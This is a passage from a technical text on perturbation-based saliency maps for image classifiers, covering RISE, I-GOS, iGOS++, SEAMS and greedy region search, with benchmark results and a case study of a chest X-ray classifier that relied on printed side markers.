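Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, covered many places at once, at random. Their method draws a grid of 7 by 7 cells, sets each cell to 1 or 0 with equal probability, enlarges the grid smoothly to slightly more than the size of the image, and crops it at a random offset. It multiplies the image by this mask, which darkens the removed areas, and runs the network. After $N$ masks, the value of pixel $u$ is

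$$S(u) = \frac{1}{N\,\mathbb{E}[M(u)]}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_c(x \odot M_i)\,M_i(u)$$

where $M_i(u)$ is the value of the $i$-th mask at that pixel and $\mathbb{E}[M(u)]$ is its average, here 0.5. Each mask therefore counts in proportion to the score it achieved. If the masks contained only zeros and ones, the formula would estimate the mean score over the masks that keep the pixel, as *Explaining by Removing* (2020) points out.

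In the head-and-tail model, this mean is 0.9 for the head, the score whenever the head is present. For the tail it is 0.85, the average of 0.9 with the head and 0.8 without it. A pixel that belongs to neither part still gets 0.65, the average over all four combinations of head and tail, so only the differences between values are informative. RISE ranks the tail almost as high as the head, although occlusion would leave the tail blank.

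RISE needs only the network's output, so it works on models whose parameters are unavailable. Petsiuk and colleagues used it on a photograph of sheep in which a network had also detected a cow, and the map for "cow" highlighted the one black sheep. On ImageNet with the classifier ResNet-50, RISE had an insertion score of 0.727 and a deletion score of 0.108, compared with 0.662 and 0.142 for a sliding square. (Higher is better for insertion and lower for deletion.)

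The disadvantage is the number of runs, 4,000 for VGG16 and 8,000 for ResNet-50. Even with that many runs, the random sampling can leave noise in the background, especially when the objects in an image differ in size. A later version, D-RISE, applies the same idea to object detectors.

### Searching for a single mask

Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, replaced the many fixed or random masks with one that an optimiser adjusts to the image. They looked for the smallest region whose removal makes the target score collapse:

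$$\min_{M}\; f_c(\Phi(x, M)) + \lambda_1\lVert 1 - M\rVert_1 + \lambda_2\sum_u \lVert\nabla M(u)\rVert_\beta^\beta$$

The first term is the target score of the masked image. The second, the size penalty, adds up $1 - M(u)$ over the mask, which is the total amount removed. The third, the total-variation penalty, adds up the differences between neighbouring mask values, each difference raised to the power $\beta$ (3 in the paper), so ragged masks are penalised more than smooth ones. The weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set how much each penalty counts.

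The network's parameters stay fixed. The program computes the gradient of the whole sum with respect to the mask, changes the mask slightly to reduce the sum, and repeats this 300 times. The saliency map is $1 - M$, which is bright where the mask removes the image.

Such a mask can cover several distant places. In the head-and-tail model with a size penalty of 0.05 per part, the sum of the score and the penalty is 0.9 with nothing removed, 0.85 without the head and 0.1 without either part, so the best mask removes both. Fong and Vedaldi also describe the opposite search, for the smallest region that preserves the score when everything else is removed. In the same example it keeps only the head, because keeping the tail too would add 0.05 to the penalty without raising the score. The first search looks for necessary regions and the second for sufficient ones, and in this example only the first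 map includes the tail.

Anyone can check a map of this kind by making the edit it describes. In one photograph of a truck, another method highlighted the rear bumper, but blurring the bumper raised the truck's probability from 0.717 to 0.850. Blurring a box chosen from Fong and Vedaldi's mask lowered it substantially. In a picture labelled "chocolate sauce", their mask covered a spoon instead of the jar of sauce, and blurring each in turn confirmed that the spoon mattered more. They suggest the network learned this from training pictures that contained more spoons than jars.

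### Fixing the area

The objective adds up quantities that have no common unit: a probability, an area and a measure of raggedness. Different weights give different masks, and Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019), in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, object that there is no clear way to compare them. Their alternative sets the area in advance and asks which region of that size best preserves the score:

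$$M_a = \underset{M \in \mathcal{M},\; \lVert M\rVert_1 = a|\Omega|}{\arg\max}\; f_c(\Phi(x, M))$$

Here $|\Omega|$ is the number of pixels, $a$ is the fraction to keep, and $\mathcal{M}$ is a set of masks with a guaranteed minimum smoothness. Repeating the search for several values of $a$ gives the smallest area that reaches a chosen score, such as the score of the full image. Fong and colleagues call the resulting mask an extremal perturbation.

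To hold the area fixed, the program sorts the mask's values and compares them with a list of zeros followed by as many ones as there are pixels in the chosen area. It penalises any difference so heavily that the penalty's exact weight hardly affects the result. To keep the mask smooth, it weights the values near each pixel by distance and gives the pixel the largest result. Ordinary averaging would reduce values of 1 to values between 0 and 1.

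On a photograph of a porcupine, keeping only the best 15% of the image gave a higher score than keeping all of it. At about 20%, removing the selected region lowered the score to roughly that of a fully blurred image, so a fifth of the image was close to both sufficient and necessary. Fong and colleagues argue that one extremal mask describes a whole family of masks, because no smaller mask does as well. In practice this is only approximately true, because they tried six areas between 5% and 80% and the optimiser may not find the best mask for each.

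### I-GOS: a better direction of descent

That last difficulty affects every method that adjusts a mask step by step, because the network's score is not a convex function of the mask. A search that always moves downhill can stop at a mask that no small change improves, even though a much better one exists elsewhere. In *Visualizing Deep Networks by Optimizing with Integrated Gradients*, Qi, Khorram and Li (2020) observed that part of the solution to Fong and Vedaldi's objective is known in advance. The mask $M = 0$ brings the score close to 0 because it replaces the whole image with the baseline, which is designed to score that low. The search is necessary only because the penalties rule out removing so much of the image.

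Their method, I-GOS, uses this knowledge to choose a direction. It replaces the gradient of the score term with an integrated gradient, an average of gradients along the straight path to the baseline. Writing $F(M)$ for the score of the masked image and $g(M)$ for the two penalties, the program moves the mask in the direction opposite to

$$\frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}\nabla F\!\left(\tfrac{s}{S}M\right) + \nabla g(M)$$

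with $S$ usually 20. At each step it first tries a large move and shortens it until the objective falls far enough.

An example with one region shows why this can help. Suppose the region has mask value $m$, the score is $\min(1, 2m)$ and the size penalty is $0.1(1 - m)$. The search starts at $m = 1$, where the score and penalty sum to 1, and the best solution is $m = 0$, where they sum to 0.1. The score is flat at the start, so the only slope comes from the penalty, which pushes $m$ upwards, and ordinary gradient descent never leaves the starting point. The integrated gradient averages a slope of 2 over the lower half of the path and 0 over the upper half, which gives about 1. This outweighs the penalty's slope of 0.1, so $m$ falls.

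Qi and colleagues could not prove that the procedure converges, and it sometimes stopped at a local optimum. They did prove that if the score is a quadratic function with its minimum at the baseline, the integrated gradient is the ordinary gradient multiplied by a constant. Any advantage must therefore come from less regular functions, such as deep networks. The most direct evidence of an advantage is that I-GOS reached a lower value of the objective than the original method with each of three penalty settings, for example 0.37 compared with 0.49. I-GOS was also faster, taking 5.7 seconds to make a 28 by 28 mask for ResNet-50, compared with 14.7 seconds for the original method and 62 seconds for a RISE map.

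### Adversarial masks

A better optimiser does not help if the mask that minimises the objective is misleading. Neural networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples, which are images with small, often invisible changes that cause a wrong prediction. An adversarial mask works similarly. It sharply lowers the target score by removing a few pixels, without covering the evidence the network used.

Fong and Vedaldi found such masks when they optimised without enough restrictions. On a photograph of a cup, the mask added structured swirls along the rim. On a photograph of a pole, it added sharp artefacts to the sky and left the pole unchanged. Both edits lowered the score, but they show how the network reacts to strange images rather than what it uses in ordinary ones.

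Thin objects are especially vulnerable. On a photograph of a daddy longlegs, which has a tiny body and very long legs, I-GOS marked the entire legs only when one of its safeguards was active. Qi and colleagues suggest that without it, breaking each leg may have been enough to reduce the network's confidence. The points where the legs break would then pass a test of necessity, but the network would not recognise the animal from those few specks alone on a blurred background.

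Finer masks make this worse. A 7 by 7 mask has 49 values, each controlling a square 32 pixels wide, so it cannot cut a leg without also covering the area around it. A 224 by 224 mask has 50,176 values and can make cuts one pixel wide. *From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers* also points out that adversarial solutions are easier to find when there are more values to adjust.

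Qi and colleagues measured the effect by removing safeguards from I-GOS on the classifier VGG19:

| Version of I-GOS | Deletion, 28×28 | Insertion, 28×28 | Deletion, 224×224 | Insertion, 224×224 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.090 | 0.570 | 0.034 | 0.525 |
| No total-variation penalty | 0.084 | 0.518 | 0.031 | 0.371 |
| No added noise | 0.087 | 0.563 | 0.056 | 0.419 |

Without the total-variation penalty, the deletion scores improve slightly, but the insertion scores fall by 0.05 for the coarse mask and 0.15 for the fine one. Adversarial masks would be expected to produce this pattern, because removing the pixels they mark sharply lowers the classifier's score, but restoring those pixels does not bring it back. The noise that I-GOS adds to the image at each point on the path matters mainly for the fine mask. Comparisons between the two resolutions are less reliable because a fine map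 restores the image in smaller pieces, which lowers the insertion score even for a good map.

Other safeguards are to use a blurred baseline, to optimise a coarse mask and enlarge it, and to shift the mask by a few random pixels at each step so that it cannot depend on exact positions. To check that these worked, Fong and Vedaldi simplified their masks for 5,000 images to plain shapes and applied them with grey, noise and blur. The scores still fell quickly with all three, although the optimiser had used only blur. These safeguards do not prevent every failure. I-GOS usually works poorly when the network's confidence is below 0.01 or its prediction is wrong, and in one such failure the score recovered only after almost every pixel had been restored. Its successor, iGOS++, explicitly requires the marked region alone to keep the score high.

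### SEAMS: sufficiency alone

Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues (2026), in *What Pixels Are Enough?*, drop the deletion test and optimise only for sufficiency. A few specks of leg cannot succeed here, because they do not reproduce the network's output. Their method, SEAMS, minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_A\,\lVert g(A(x_M)) - g(x)\rVert^2 + \lambda\alpha$$

where $g$ is the output to preserve, $x_M$ is the masked image, $A$ is a random change such as a crop, rotation or blur, and $\alpha$ is a budget that limits the average value of the mask. The program adjusts the budget together with the mask. The output can be a class probability or one of the network's internal representations. The squared difference also penalises a mask that raises the output above its original value, which an extremal perturbation is free to do.

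SEAMS fills the removed area with a mixture of two copies of the same image, one heavily blurred and the other distorted by rotations, swirls and colour changes. The distorted copy discourages masks that rely on colours or textures remaining in the blurred one. The selected pixels are sufficient when combined with this filling, but Trędowicz and colleagues warn that a different filling could change the mask.

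One comparison of SEAMS with other methods used ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. When the top 10% of pixels were kept and the rest were estimated from their surroundings, the average probability of the target class was 74% for SEAMS. The best competitor, a gradient-based method called DAVE, reached 56%, iGOS++ 43% and extremal perturbations 24%. SEAMS also led when pixels were removed starting with the least important, with an area under the curve of 68.1, compared with 61.9 for DAVE and 59.3 for iGOS++. Both tests measure sufficiency, so they favour a method that optimises only for sufficiency.

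The size of the mask also affects these results. On 100 images, SEAMS scored 79.6% in the 10% test after 50 optimisation steps, which took about 5 seconds per image, and 73.1% after 500 steps, which took about 49 seconds. More steps make the mask sparser, so it ranks fewer pixels, and some of the 10% used in the test must then come from pixels with nearly equal mask values.

When an image contains several objects of the same kind, such as a basket of strawberries or a row of monitors, SEAMS tends to highlight only one or a few of them. Trędowicz and colleagues regard this as correct, because one strawberry is enough to preserve the prediction. But the other strawberries may be just as useful to the network, and removing the highlighted one might not change the prediction. We can therefore draw conclusions from such a map about the pixels it highlights, but almost none about the rest.

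An image can contain several sufficient regions, which also limits comparisons between networks. For class probabilities, masks from different random starts on a small vision transformer had an average IoU of 0.62, while masks from that network and a convolutional one, ConvNeXt-Tiny, had an IoU of 0.13. Trędowicz and colleagues conclude that the two networks select different evidence, but the low overlap does not show that either network would fail on the other's region.

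### Greedy search and PhaseWin

A program can also search over whole regions without using gradients. *From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers* reports that a search on a low-resolution 7 by 7 grid found small sufficient regions much more effectively than I-GOS did.

Greedy region search divides the image into, for example, 50 superpixels, which are patches of similar colour, and ranks them one at a time. If $G(S)$ is the target score with only the regions in $S$ visible and $U$ is the full set of regions, a common objective is

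$$F(S) = G(S) + 1 - G(U \setminus S)$$

which is high when $S$ is both sufficient and necessary. The search tries each remaining region, keeps the one that raises $F$ most, and repeats until it has ranked them all. In the head-and-tail model, the head comes first with a gain of 1.0, and the tail follows with a gain of 0.8. The search therefore gives the tail substantial credit, although removing it alone would change nothing.

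Ranking 50 regions requires testing 50 candidates, then 49, and so on, for a total of 1,275 tests. Each test takes two runs of the network, one with the candidate set of regions kept and one with it removed, so the search takes up to 2,550 runs. Ranking 100 regions takes up to 10,100 runs.

Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PhaseWin*, reduce this cost by avoiding repeated tests of weak candidates. In each phase, PhaseWin tests all the remaining regions once and accepts the best. It discards regions whose gains are very small by comparison, postpones the middling ones, and retests only the strongest, within a window of 16 candidates. When these no longer bring large enough gains, a new phase begins. On 5,000 ImageNet images that CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with text, had classified correctly, the results were:

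| Method | Insertion | Deletion | Runs per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy search | 0.824 | 0.139 | 1,736 |
| PhaseWin | 0.799 | 0.163 | 872 |
| RISE | 0.636 | 0.316 | 5,000 |
| iGOS++ | 0.522 | 0.415 | – |

Across nine such comparisons, which covered three networks and both correct and wrong predictions, PhaseWin reached 92.5% of greedy search's insertion score with 55% as many runs.

The large lead over RISE and iGOS++ calls for caution because the objective $F$ rewards a high score when regions are inserted and a low score when they are deleted, the same quantities that the evaluation measures. Gu and colleagues also averaged the other methods' pixel maps over the 50 superpixels before scoring them, which discards the fine detail that iGOS++ is designed to produce. The table shows that the search optimises its objective well, but it is weaker evidence that the maps would do better on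 an independent test.

Gu and colleagues also correct a theoretical argument for greedy search. When an objective never falls as regions are added and has diminishing returns, meaning that a region adds less the more regions are already present, greedy search is certain to reach at least about 63% of the best possible value. They show that $F$ cannot have diminishing returns except in the trivial case where each region always adds the same amount. The reason is a symmetry in the formula. Whether a region enters first or last, its gain is

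$$\big[G(\{e\}) - G(\emptyset)\big] + \big[G(U) - G(U \setminus \{e\})\big]$$

A gain that can never increase and ends where it began must be constant. The paper's own guarantee instead requires that the evidence fall into blocks and that the first region from each block bring most of that block's gain.

Greedy search can miss the best small set of regions when regions matter only in combination. Suppose region A alone gives a score of 0.4, B and C give 0.1 each, and B and C together give 0.9. A greedy search for sufficient regions picks A first, so it cannot choose B and C as its pair. In *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution*, Gu and colleagues address this with TRACE, which samples sets of a fixed size, keeps the highest-scoring ones, and makes their regions more likely to be sampled in the next round. The resulting set can be used as a map or as the start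 of a greedy ranking. Starting from such a set raised the insertion score from 0.772 to 0.889 in one example, where a vision-language model had wrongly answered "yes" to a question about an image.

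## iGOS++: a mask that must pass both tests

I-GOS is vulnerable to adversarial masks because it tests a mask only by removing the marked pixels. *iGOS++* (Khorram, Lawson and Li, 2021) adds the opposite test, which keeps only those pixels. The algorithm, whose name comes from "integrated gradient optimized saliency", searches for a small region that is both necessary, meaning the target score collapses without it, and sufficient, meaning the region keeps the score high on its own.

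Khorram and colleagues illustrate the difference with one image. Removing the pixels that I-GOS ranked highest lowered the network's confidence quickly, which gives a good deletion score. But when only the top 6% of pixels were visible, its confidence in the class was just 1.4%. With the top 6% from the iGOS++ map, it was 99.2%.

### Two masks and their product

As before, a mask value of 1 keeps a pixel of the image $x$ and 0 replaces it with the baseline. The marked region is therefore where the mask is close to 0. Two scores describe how a mask $M$ performs:

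$$R(M) = f_c(\Phi(x, M)), \qquad K(M) = f_c(\Phi(x, 1 - M))$$

$R$ is the target score after removing the marked region, and $K$ is the score when only the marked region remains. A good mask has a low $R$ and a high $K$.

The simplest approach would be to find one mask that minimises $R(M) - K(M)$ plus the penalties for size and raggedness. Khorram and colleagues instead optimise a deletion mask $M_D$ and an insertion mask $M_I$ together, and link them through their product $M = M_D \odot M_I$:

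$$\min_{M_D,\,M_I}\; R(M_D) - K(M_I) + R(M) - K(M) + g(M)$$

The term $R(M_D)$ pushes the deletion mask towards a necessary region, and $-K(M_I)$ pushes the insertion mask towards a sufficient one. The product $M$ of the two masks is 0 wherever either mask is 0, so it marks the union of the two regions. $R(M)$ and $-K(M)$ apply both tests to this combined region, and $g(M)$ penalises its size and raggedness. The saliency map is $1 - M$.

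This discourages adversarial masks. Suppose, for example, that a network gives a photograph of a daddy longlegs a score of 0.9. Breaking each leg at one point lowers the score to 0.1, and so does removing the whole animal. Showing only the broken points gives 0, while showing only the animal gives 0.8. I-GOS uses only the score after removal, which is 0.1 in both cases, so its size penalty favours marking the few broken points. In iGOS++, where lower is better, the four score terms add up to 0.2 if both masks mark the points and to −1.4 if both mark the animal.

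The two masks could still differ, with the insertion mask marking the animal and the deletion mask marking a few adversarial pixels in the background. The penalty discourages this because it applies only to the product of the masks, so a pixel adds the same penalty whether one mask marks it or both do. Once the insertion mask has marked the animal, marking it in the deletion mask too adds no penalty, but marking adversarial pixels elsewhere would.

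In the head-and-tail model, where the score is the larger of 0.9 for the head and 0.8 for the tail, marking both parts gives the best value of the objective. The values in the table apply when both masks mark the same region and each marked part adds a penalty of 0.05.

| Marked region | $R$ | $K$ | Four score terms | Total with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.9 | 0 | 1.8 | 1.80 |
| Tail | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.25 |
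| Head | 0.8 | 0.9 | −0.2 | −0.15 |
| Head and tail | 0 | 0.9 | −1.8 | −1.70 |

A search for sufficiency alone would stop at the head. In iGOS++, the deletion mask has to cover both parts, because either one left visible would keep the score high. The insertion mask may mark only the head, but the product of the two masks still marks both parts.

When the two masks are equal, the four terms sum to $2(R - K)$. Minimising this is equivalent to maximising the objective $F$ of the greedy region search, which also rewards a set of regions for being sufficient and necessary. The greedy search ranks whole patches, whereas iGOS++ can adjust every pixel separately. Such fine masks are the most prone to adversarial solutions, so iGOS++ needs a stronger smoothness penalty.

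### Bilateral total variation

The penalty has two parts, one for the size of the marked region and one for its shape:

$$g(M) = \lambda_1\lVert 1 - M\rVert_1 + \lambda_2\sum_u e^{-\nabla x(u)^2/\sigma^2}\,\lVert\nabla M(u)\rVert_\beta^\beta$$

The sum is called bilateral total variation. Ordinary total variation treats differences between neighbouring mask values alike wherever they occur. The bilateral version multiplies each difference by a weight that depends on $\nabla x(u)$, how sharply the image itself changes at pixel $u$. (This is a gradient within the picture, not the gradient of the network's score.) The constant $\sigma$ sets how sharp a change must be to count as an edge:

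| Change in the image at the pixel | Weight |
|---|---|
| None | 1 |
| $0.5\sigma$ | 0.78 |
| $\sigma$ | 0.37 |
| $2\sigma$ | 0.018 |

The penalty for a mask boundary through a flat area is therefore about 55 times the penalty for the same boundary along an edge with a gradient of $2\sigma$. *From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers* says the purpose is to discourage the mask from changing within a single part of an object.

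The effect is largest for thin objects. For example, a leg might be 3 pixels wide and 100 pixels long, of one colour, with edges of $2\sigma$ against a plain background. If each pair of neighbouring pixels where the mask jumps from 1 to 0 counts as one unit, marking the whole leg creates a boundary of 206 units, all along the leg's edges. Marking only a 3 by 3 square in the middle of the leg creates a boundary of 12 units, 6 along its edges and 6 across it.

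| | Ordinary total variation | Bilateral total variation |
|---|---|---|
| Whole leg | 206 | 3.8 |
| Small square across the leg | 12 | 6.1 |

Ordinary total variation strongly favours the small square cut, which is what an adversarial mask needs, while the bilateral version slightly favours the whole leg. The size penalty still favours the square, which has 9 pixels to the leg's 300. The insertion terms must outweigh this penalty, which they can do if the network recognises the leg but not the square.

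One drawback of the formula is that it penalizes mask boundaries only lightly along strong image edges, whether or not the network responds to those edges. A mask can follow the outline of a sharply printed object with almost no penalty, but a mask around an equally important region with soft edges, such as a hazy patch in a lung, is penalized nearly as much as under ordinary total variation. In a strongly textured area such as gravel, most weights are small, so the penalty does little to prevent scattered masks. A crisp outline in an iGOS++ map is therefore partly a product of the penalty and is weak evidence that the network uses the outline.

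### The search

As in I-GOS, the search follows integrated gradients instead of ordinary ones because the score can be flat at the current mask. The method relies on knowing a mask that would be ideal if there were no penalties. For iGOS++, this is a mask of zeros for all four terms. It removes the whole image, which brings $R$ close to 0, and it also marks the whole image, so $K$ equals the original score. For each term, the program can therefore average the gradient along the path from the current mask to zero:

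$$\frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}\nabla R\!\left(\tfrac{s}{S}M\right) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}\nabla K\!\left(\tfrac{s}{S}M\right)$$

For $R$ the path runs towards the baseline image, and for $K$ it runs towards the original image.

The insertion terms need the integrated gradient because a network may not respond until a good part of the evidence is visible. Suppose a single region has mask value $m$ and the network's score from that region alone is $\max(0, 1 - 2m)$, which stays at 0 until half of the region is restored. The search starts at $m = 1$, where the score and its slope are both 0, so ordinary gradient descent would not reveal the region. Along the path to $m = 0$, the slope is 0 for the first half and −2 for the second. The average is −1, so following the integrated gradient lowers $m$.

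The complete loop is:

1. Start with both masks at 1 everywhere, so that nothing is marked.
2. Enlarge the masks to the size of the image and multiply them to get $M$.
3. For each of the four score terms, compute the gradient at $S$ points on the path to zero, adding fresh random noise to the image at each point, and average the results.
4. Combine the four averages, with a minus sign for the insertion terms, and add the ordinary gradient of the penalty. The result is the total gradient $T$.
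5. Move both masks against $T$ by a large step, and keep their values between 0 and 1.
6. If the objective has not fallen far enough, shorten the step and try again from the same starting point.
7. Repeat from step 2 for a fixed number of iterations, then return $1 - M$ as the map.

The noise in step 3 makes it harder for the masks to exploit a precise pattern of pixel values. Steps 5 and 6 are a backtracking line search. Writing $L$ for the objective and $\alpha$ for the step size, the program accepts a step when

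$$L(M - \alpha T) \le L(M) - c\,\alpha\,\lVert T\rVert^2$$

where $c$ is a small constant and $M$ here stands for both masks. This is a revised form of the Armijo condition, a standard rule that requires a longer step to produce a larger improvement.

The revision replaces the objective's own gradient with $T$, so a short enough step is no longer guaranteed to pass, as it would be with the ordinary gradient of a smooth function. With $T$, a short step can make the objective worse even though a long one improves it. In the earlier I-GOS example, the score was $\min(1, 2m)$ and the penalty was $0.1(1 - m)$. Moving from $m = 1$ to $m = 0.5$ raises the total from 1 to 1.05, but moving to $m = 0.4$ lowers it to 0.86. Starting with a large step lets the search skip the values of $m$ where the total rises.

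The public code, *Integrated-Gradient Optimized Saliency Maps (iGOS++/I-GOS)*, by the users Lawsonty, khorrams and mingqiJ, includes an example with 20 iterations, 20 points on each path and penalty weights of 10 and 20. With these settings, the four terms require 4 × 20 × 20 = 1,600 forward and backward passes, not counting the line search. I-GOS, with one score term, would need 400. In a benchmark by Trędowicz and colleagues, iGOS++ used about 5,500 passes and took 21.7 seconds per image, compared with 1.1 seconds for DAVE, a gradient-based method.

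### Results on ImageNet

Khorram and colleagues tested the algorithm on 5,000 ImageNet images with two convolutional networks, ResNet50 and VGG19. The comparison with I-GOS shows what the insertion test added. (Lower is better for deletion and higher for insertion.)

| Network and mask size | Measure | I-GOS | iGOS++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, 7×7 | Deletion | 0.1607 | 0.1810 |
| ResNet50, 7×7 | Insertion | 0.66 | 0.73 |
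| ResNet50, 224×224 | Deletion | 0.0420 | 0.0328 |
| ResNet50, 224×224 | Insertion | 0.5846 | 0.7261 |
| VGG19, 224×224 | Deletion | 0.0336 | 0.0344 |

The clearest gain is in insertion at full resolution on ResNet50, where the score rose by 24%. The I-GOS score on this test falls from 0.66 to 0.58 as its masks become finer, while the iGOS++ score stays at about 0.73. This is expected if the extra terms prevent adversarial masks, which are mainly a problem at fine resolutions.

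*iGOS++* claims better performance than earlier methods at all resolutions, but the deletion scores do not fully support this. I-GOS has a better deletion score on ResNet50 at 7×7 and a very slightly better one on VGG19 at 224×224. The 7×7 result makes sense because a coarse mask has little room for adversarial solutions, so I-GOS can optimize for deletion alone, while iGOS++ gives up some deletion performance to satisfy the insertion test. At 224×224 on ResNet50, iGOS++ improved both scores, so the insertion terms and the new penalty seem to have helped it find necessary regions there as well.

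The Oregon State group later argued in its retrospective that insertion is much more important than deletion, because a mask that changes only a few pixels can score very well on deletion. This is a good reason to distrust a low deletion score on its own. But a high insertion score for iGOS++ is not independent evidence, because the method directly optimises a similar quantity.

Khorram and colleagues also tested versions of iGOS++ with parts removed or replaced. One simpler version optimised a single mask with an insertion term added to the objective. It did much worse than iGOS++ at 28×28 but not clearly worse at the other resolutions, so the evidence for optimising two linked masks comes mostly from one mask size. Dropping bilateral total variation improved the deletion score but lowered the insertion score. Qi and colleagues saw the same pattern when they removed the smoothness penalty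 from I-GOS, which suggests that the masks became more adversarial without it.

In more recent tests by other researchers, iGOS++ ranked near the top on both measures but first on neither. Trędowicz and colleagues compared ten methods on ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, and nine of them on another, DeiT-III-B/16. In the deletion test, they replaced the most important pixels first, using values estimated from the surroundings. In the insertion test, they started from a uniform image and restored the most important pixels first.

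| Method | Deletion, ViT | Insertion, ViT | Deletion, DeiT-III | Insertion, DeiT-III |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iGOS++ | 27.4 | 53.2 | 27.9 | 58.2 |
| SEAMS | 39.7 | 64.9 | 39.2 | 66.3 |
| LeGrad | 23.2 | 50.0 | 23.7 | 55.9 |
| DAVE | 64.7 | 57.7 | 62.0 | 56.5 |
| Extremal perturbations | 44.4 | 48.8 | 47.8 | 48.8 |

SEAMS, which optimises only for sufficiency, was best at insertion but clearly worse than iGOS++ at deletion. LeGrad, a gradient-based method for transformers, was slightly better than iGOS++ at deletion but worse at insertion. iGOS++ came third on both measures for ViT-B/16 and second on both for DeiT-III-B/16. No other method in the comparison did as well on its weaker measure, as expected from an objective that includes both tests. These results also matter because the networks are transformers, whereas Khorram and colleagues developed iGOS++ on convolutional networks.

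All of these scores depend on what replaces the missing pixels. The Oregon State group examined this in *Comparing the Decision-Making Mechanisms by Transformers and CNNs via Explanation Methods* (2022), which used iGOS++ to make a map with one network and then measured how well it worked on another. The main experiments used a heavily blurred baseline. A baseline of zeros produced similar trends, so the comparisons between networks did not depend entirely on the blur. The two baselines could still give different maps for a particular photograph.

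### Adversarial images

*iGOS++* includes two more checks, one with random labels and one with adversarial images. Random labels are a useful check because a method that only traced the most prominent shapes in a picture would produce much the same map for any label.

An adversarial image is one that somebody has altered to make the network give a wrong answer with high confidence, and the saliency map has to explain that wrong answer. In the published example, a network correctly classified a photograph of a butterfly but classified an adversarial version as a Persian cat. The two iGOS++ maps were quite different, although a person would see a butterfly in both pictures.

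The insertion curves also differed. The score for an ordinary image should rise as soon as the most important pixels appear, but the score for the adversarial image rose only when almost the whole picture was back. No small region was enough for a high "Persian cat" score, presumably because the adversarial pattern was spread across the image. Khorram and colleagues point out that the deletion curve alone would have been misleading here, because removing a few pixels can destroy such a pattern and quickly lower the score.

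This is encouraging evidence that the insertion test can expose a prediction that isn't based on any small part of the image. But a low insertion score can also mean that the search failed or that the network uses a large part of an ordinary scene. A low score is therefore a reason to be suspicious of the map, but it doesn't identify the cause.

### The letter on the chest X-rays

The chest X-ray classifier mentioned earlier sorted images into normal, pneumonia and COVID-19. It was a version of COVID-Next, an open-source classifier based on COVID-Net but with about a fifth as many parameters. COVID-Next's documentation, *COVID Next Pytorch*, warns that the COVID-19 images were too few and not varied enough for the network to be reliable in practice.

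The printed text that iGOS++ highlighted in some images included the letter "R", which radiographers add to mark the patient's right side. The letter carries no information about disease. Grad-CAM maps of the same network highlighted only the general chest area, because their resolution was too low to pick out a letter.

The editing test described earlier used X-rays of patients with pneumonia, which the network classified as normal after heavy blurring. When Khorram and colleagues restored only the printed text, the classification changed to COVID-19. In one case, restoring the top 6% of the pixels in the map, which included the "R", gave a COVID-19 confidence of 43%. That is not much above the 33% that an even split among the three classes would give, but it made COVID-19 the top prediction while the lungs were unreadable. In other examples, removing the text from an otherwise complete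 X-ray caused a wrong classification, so the text was sufficient for some predictions and necessary for others.

The likely cause is how researchers assembled such datasets early in the pandemic. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) built a typical one for *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, combining 408 COVID-19 images from scientific publications and websites with 112,120 images without COVID-19 from a single American hospital. Any consistent difference between the sources, including the style of the side markers, predicts the label. A network trained on these images can therefore learn to recognise where an X-ray came from rather than signs of disease.

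After finding the problem, Khorram and colleagues removed the text from the images, trained the network again and compared the results:

| | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Original images | 95.75 | 91.85 |
| Images without text | 95.70 | 94.49 |

Precision is the share of the network's positive answers that are correct, and recall is the share of actual cases it finds. After the data cleaning, recall rose by 2.64 points, so the network missed about a third fewer cases. Precision fell by 0.05 points, although *iGOS++* states in its abstract that the cleaning significantly improved both.

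It is also unclear which classes the recall improved for. *COVID Next Pytorch* reports precision and recall averaged over the three classes. If Khorram and colleagues did the same, part of the gain could come from better recognition of pneumonia or healthy lungs rather than COVID-19.

A larger limitation is that the original network was tested on X-rays with text and the new one on X-rays without it, so the comparison mixes the effects of better training and different test images. Testing both networks on both sets would have separated these effects. The improvement is also a little surprising, because removing the text should have made the task harder if the text predicted the label equally well in the training and test images. Perhaps the text was misleading often enough to do harm, as it was for the blurred pneumonia cases, but the published scores are not enough to confirm this.

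DeGrave and colleagues ran a stronger test on their own COVID-19 classifiers. They swapped the side markers between an X-ray with COVID-19 and one without, and each prediction shifted toward the class of the X-ray the new marker came from. Swapping random patches of the same size, as a control, had significantly less effect. The classifiers also lost about half of their predictive performance on X-rays from other hospitals.

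Their results suggest that a network retrained on images without text could still rely on other shortcuts, such as how the patient was standing. Saliency maps of their classifiers also highlighted the edges of the images and the position of the shoulders, and moving the collarbones to the top of an X-ray raised the predicted odds of COVID-19. Some of these shortcuts worked in both their datasets, so good performance at a new hospital would not rule them out.

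The X-ray case does show that detailed maps can help find possible shortcuts. *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays*, a later comparison across several hospitals, found something similar with different methods. Grad-CAM mostly highlighted the lower lungs and the outline of the heart. Finer gradient maps of the same classifier also highlighted heart-monitor wires, tubes and printed annotations. The paper treats these only as possible shortcuts. Showing that the classifier relies on them would require editing the images.

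### Low confidence and wrong predictions

iGOS++ shares the main limit of I-GOS: it works poorly when the network's confidence is very low or its prediction is wrong. In XAITK's *Integrated-Gradient Optimized Saliency Maps (iGOS++/I-GOS)*, an entry in a public collection of explanation tools, the developers attribute this to the use of gradients along a path from the image to the baseline.

The completeness of integrated gradients, described earlier, shows why low confidence is a problem. At the start of the search, the integrated gradient of each score term, summed over all pixels, equals the image's score minus the baseline's. If the baseline scores 0, an image that scores 0.9 gives a total of 0.9, and an image that scores 0.01 gives a total of only 0.01. The penalties are equally strong in both cases, so when confidence is low, the mask depends mostly on the penalties and on noise.

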